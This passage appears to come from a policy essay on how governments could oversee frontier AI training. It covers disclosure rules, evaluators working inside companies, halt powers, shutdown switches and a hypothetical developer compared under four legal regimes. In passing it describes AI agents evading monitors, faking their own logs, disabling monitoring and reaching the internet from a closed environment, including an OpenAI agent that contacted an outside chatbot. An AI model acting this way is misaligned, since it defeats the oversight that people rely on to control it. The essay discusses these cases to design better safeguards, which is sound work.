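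Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). His claim is hard to confirm because developers usually keep their compute figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, matching Europe's, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

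A lower threshold would help for a while, but if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in three years. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. Disclosure rules could cover every model made by a company that spends more than a set amount on AI, and the regulator could add a smaller company if tests show that its model is dangerous.

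OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could also game a limit on loss, or respond by doing more reinforcement learning, so a limit based on any single number seems unlikely to work for long.

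### What the report should contain

An official who knows only that a training run used 3 × 10^26 operations cannot tell whether to stop it. A more useful report would explain what the model can do, which systems it can reach, how people supervise it and how quickly they could shut it down. SB 53 already requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what developers should disclose about the models. They propose questions such as how long a model works without human direction, what share of the changes to training code an expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested the model's ability to fool its monitors.

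Suppose a developer reports that its agents work alone for up to eight hours, can edit the code that trains the next model, and got past the company's monitoring in 30 of 100 staged attacks. An official could then require a person to approve every edit to that code until the monitoring improved, but would have no basis for doing so if the company had said only that it "maintains robust oversight."

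Some of this information already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research the company's own models perform, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every job on their chips. In their illustration, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing power normally and 20% during an agreed slowdown. They think a company could cheat their basic system, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

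These reports would expose business secrets. A rival might infer from a sudden shift in computing power that a new model was coming, and could even speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. That seems a reasonable compromise, but the public would have to rely on others to check the details.

### How officials can check it

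A yearly audit can show whether a developer follows its written procedures, but it may miss a fault that lasts a week. Evaluators who work inside the company have a better chance of catching such a fault. Anthropic's October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees' and likened them to examiners stationed inside banks. Charnock and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

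Even when a developer gives evaluators access, outsiders may not learn what the evaluators saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers advance. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on redacted material.

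A regulator needs the unredacted version, as the FRONTIER Act recognises. Under the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary could also decide whether a developer had redacted too much from the public copy. The law should also guarantee the evaluators' access, since a company that admits them voluntarily can ask them to leave. Evaluators should rotate between companies, because they may become reluctant to criticise people they have worked with for years.

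Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does. At DuPont, someone who knew about the cord blood result could have told EPA in 1981. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect employees from retaliation by their company. Some employees will be mistaken or hold a grudge, so a tip should start an inquiry, not lead directly to a halt.

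The agency also needs its own investigative power to follow up on tips. Subpoenas may not be enough, given California's allegation that OpenAI answered them mostly with public information. European officials can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, and any American equivalent should have the same power.

### Candour and punishment

Companies become more careful about what they write down as regulators gain easier access to their records. They may even avoid learning about a danger, as DuPont did when it put off a health study until someone sued. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine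 or suspension if the FAA later pursues it, though crimes and accidents do not qualify.

A crash in December 1974 had shown the need for such a system. A TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction on their approach to Washington. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

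An AI engineer who misconfigures a test environment could receive similar protection. Companies are a harder case, because a developer that has hidden escapes for months should not avoid a penalty by reporting them late. EPA's 1991 amnesty suggests that leniency brings in overdue reports but needs clear terms. A better rule would reduce penalties for prompt and complete reports while leaving the regulator free to stop the activity.

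A developer may fear a halt more than a fine, so the penalty for hiding a danger has to be large. Suppose a 14-day halt would cost a developer $5 million a day, or $70 million, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover a hidden test result. Hiding the result is then cheaper unless the penalty exceeds $700 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter this developer even if discovery were certain. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough only if the developer's turnover exceeded about $23 billion.

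### A separate investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 and later made it fully independent of the transport department. It can subpoena evidence and criticise regulators as well as companies, and people suing over an accident cannot use its reports as evidence. It cannot regulate or punish anyone or ground aircraft, but the transport secretary must respond to its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

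The government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to do similar work on computer intrusions, but on a much weaker legal basis. The board rested on an executive order and had no subpoena power. It still produced a useful report in 2024 on how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service, which found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating the hacking of American phone companies. Biden's AI reporting order was revoked the same month. Both events are good evidence that an AI investigator would need a statute.

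Such a board could have investigated the Hugging Face attack without accepting the limits that OpenAI set for its outside reviewers. Agents can fake their own logs, so the board would need to secure evidence quickly, and the law should require developers to keep logs where their models cannot alter them. A permanent staff would cost money even in quiet years. The board also could not replace an official with emergency powers, because a thorough investigation can take a year or more.

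### Someone to read the reports

The regulator should assign each developer a named official, with a deputy, to read its reports. By a set deadline, the official would have to act, request more information or close the matter, and record the reasons. This would have helped at EPA, which overlooked DuPont's GenX notices, and at NHTSA, where a panel rejected an investigation of the Cobalt without writing down why. Two days might be enough for a first response to a dangerous test result, and thirty days for a routine report.

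A deadline can also encourage an overworked official to close cases too quickly. An outside auditor could check a sample of closed cases every year, but the office would still need enough staff. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year, or $2 million for each of five large developers. Broader fees than those in the FRONTIER Act would protect the office from annual budget fights, though the office should receive the fees even when it angers the companies that pay them. AI companies will probably still offer better salaries, so the office may have to borrow specialists from universities and other agencies.

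### Authority to act before the facts are settled

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve customers one by one. Like the FDA's requests for new drug labels before 2007, this request depended on the company's cooperation because it was not an order.

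A regulator that can order only a complete ban may hesitate to use it. Graduated orders give it smaller steps, such as requiring extra monitoring, cutting a model off from the internet, limiting who can use it, or pausing training. The FRONTIER Act allows such partial restrictions. California's DMV showed their value when it barred Waymo from freeways but left its city service running.

The regulator also needs to act on incomplete evidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still unsure what it meant. The law could therefore let the regulator order a 14-day halt on reasonable grounds to suspect serious danger. To extend the halt, the regulator would have to show that the danger was more likely than not. A judge with a technical adviser could review the halt within five days, much sooner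 than the FRONTIER Act would generally allow.

Some decisions can be easier to make before a crisis. The regulator and the developer would agree on which finding leads to which action before either knows whom the rule will hurt.

| Finding | Action agreed in advance | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A test suggests that a model has crossed a danger threshold | Pause training and internal use the same day | An outside evaluator repeats the test, and the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate |
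| An agent reaches the internet from a closed environment | Stop every job in that environment at once | The developer closes the gap and an evaluator fails to get through it |
| An agent disables its monitoring | Stop all agents with the same permissions | Monitoring works again and staff have reviewed the logs |
| Someone steals a model's parameters | Cut off outside access to the developer's remaining copies | Investigators find how the thief got in, and the developer fixes it |

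Developers' own safety frameworks contain promises of this kind, but leading companies have already weakened some of theirs. A statute could forbid a developer to loosen its commitments during a training run. Pachocki has proposed a similar agreement among companies not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Rules agreed in advance will sometimes fit the facts badly, so the regulator should be able to waive them if it publishes its reasons.

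A stricter approach would put the burden of proof on the developer from the start, as permits do for driverless cars. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries. Requiring them now would delay safe runs as well as dangerous ones, and officials might approve weak arguments because no better ones existed. It seems better to begin with temporary halts and require safety cases for the most capable models as methods improve.

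### Stopping a run in practice

An order to halt achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company now contains models during research. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central "Control Room" can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. If the Control Room fails, frontier models' output also stops.

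On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster way to stop the job would have saved little time unless someone had been ready to use it. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which is a good example of deciding in advance when to stop.

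A regulator could require every large developer to build a similar shutdown switch and test it in surprise drills. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from one, so stopping a run need not waste the work already done. But the switch cannot reach a copy that someone has stolen or that a model has sent to an outside computer. Using it by mistake would also interrupt harmless research, so access needs careful control.

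### False alarms, capture, leaks and competition

A halt on weak evidence should be short, because a regulator that acts on such evidence will sometimes be wrong. Suppose developers carry out 20 large training runs a year, of which two are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 of each, so half the halts will be mistakes. If a halt costs $5 million a day, 14-day halts of safe runs will cost $126 million a year. If each dangerous run has a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a halt prevents it, the halts will save an average of $180 million a year. With 90-day halts, the cost for safe runs alone would be $810 million a year, which is more than the halts would save.

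Regulatory capture is a more serious worry, because some of the companies the rules would bind are asking for them. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

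Sacks has a point, since Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new competitor cannot. But a rule isn't wrong just because companies have an interest in it. Congress can limit the expensive duties to companies that spend billions on AI. It can also have the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. And it could require officials to wait before they join a company they have regulated.

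Collecting every developer's secrets in one office would make it a target for spies. The office could reduce this danger by inspecting sensitive records at each company and taking away only its conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read documents on site and limit what the auditors copy. These precautions slow inspections and do not remove the risk that inspectors will leak what they learn.

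Delays could also help foreign rivals that face no such rules. A two-week halt is unlikely to change which country leads, and the security problems it forces a developer to fix may be the ones a foreign thief would have used. Amodei's waiting period is riskier, because a company that produced two much stronger models a year and waited 90 days after each would spend about half the year unable to use its best model to build the next one. The case for that depends on other countries slowing down as well, or on the danger being great enough to justify losing ground.

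### One test result under four regimes

Larkfield is a hypothetical developer with $8 billion in revenue last year and $15 billion in AI spending over three years. It is training a model, and the training has used more than 10^26 operations. On day 0, the model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network without help in six of ten attempts. Larkfield's own safety framework sets the danger threshold at five. The model has not escaped or deceived anyone, and nobody has been harmed. Larkfield plans to give its staff access to the model on day 20 and to release it on day 60.

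OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company faced a similar decision over Astra in August 2026, when the evidence of danger was still preliminary.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | All the features above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials learn of the result | Day 60 | Day 15 | Day 60 | Day 1 |
| Earliest order to stop | None under the Act | Day 20 | About day 150 | Day 4, after an agreed pause on day 0 |
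| Could the order stop training? | No | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |

Under SB 53, the result is not a critical safety incident, so Larkfield does not have to report it within 15 days. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model on day 60. The state might receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal use somewhat before or after that date, depending on the company's schedule. If Larkfield's framework promised a pause and the company kept training, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but would first have to learn that training had continued.

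Under the FRONTIER Act, assuming all its rules are in force, Larkfield again has no duty to report the result as an incident. But the company is large enough to need a licensed verifier. Suppose the verifier asks for recent test results on day 5 and concludes on day 12 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce by day 15. The Secretary gives Larkfield a few days to fix the problem, then issues a provisional order on day 20. That order expires by day 65 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.

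If the verifier instead judges the danger serious but not imminent, nobody can use the emergency power, and Larkfield can release the model on day 60. The verifier must send the Under Secretary a supplemental report within seven days, by day 19, if the result invalidates its earlier assessment. Larkfield then has 21 days to respond to the Under Secretary.

In Europe, the Commission already knows about the training run because the model passed 10^25 operations, but it may not know about the test. If Larkfield has signed the EU's code of practice, it must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release, on day 60. If the Commission then spends 30 days obtaining documents and 60 evaluating the model, it could order a restriction or recall around day 150. It might act sooner if it had asked about the run earlier, but the Act sets no deadline.

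With all the features in place, Larkfield pauses the run on day 0 because it agreed to do so in advance. It reports the result on day 1 to a named official and to the evaluator working in its offices. The evaluator repeats the test on day 3, and the model succeeds in seven of ten attempts. On day 4 the regulator orders a 14-day halt, and a judge reviews the order by day 9. Larkfield uses the time to strengthen its security and monitoring. By day 18, the regulator must let training resume, perhaps with conditions, or meet the higher standard of proof for a longer halt.

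If the evaluator had found on day 3 that somebody had left a password in the copied network, making the test far too easy, training could have resumed on day 4, with the false alarm delaying Larkfield by four days. If Larkfield had never run the test, all four regimes would have started late, but the evaluator would have noticed the missing result when the test was due.
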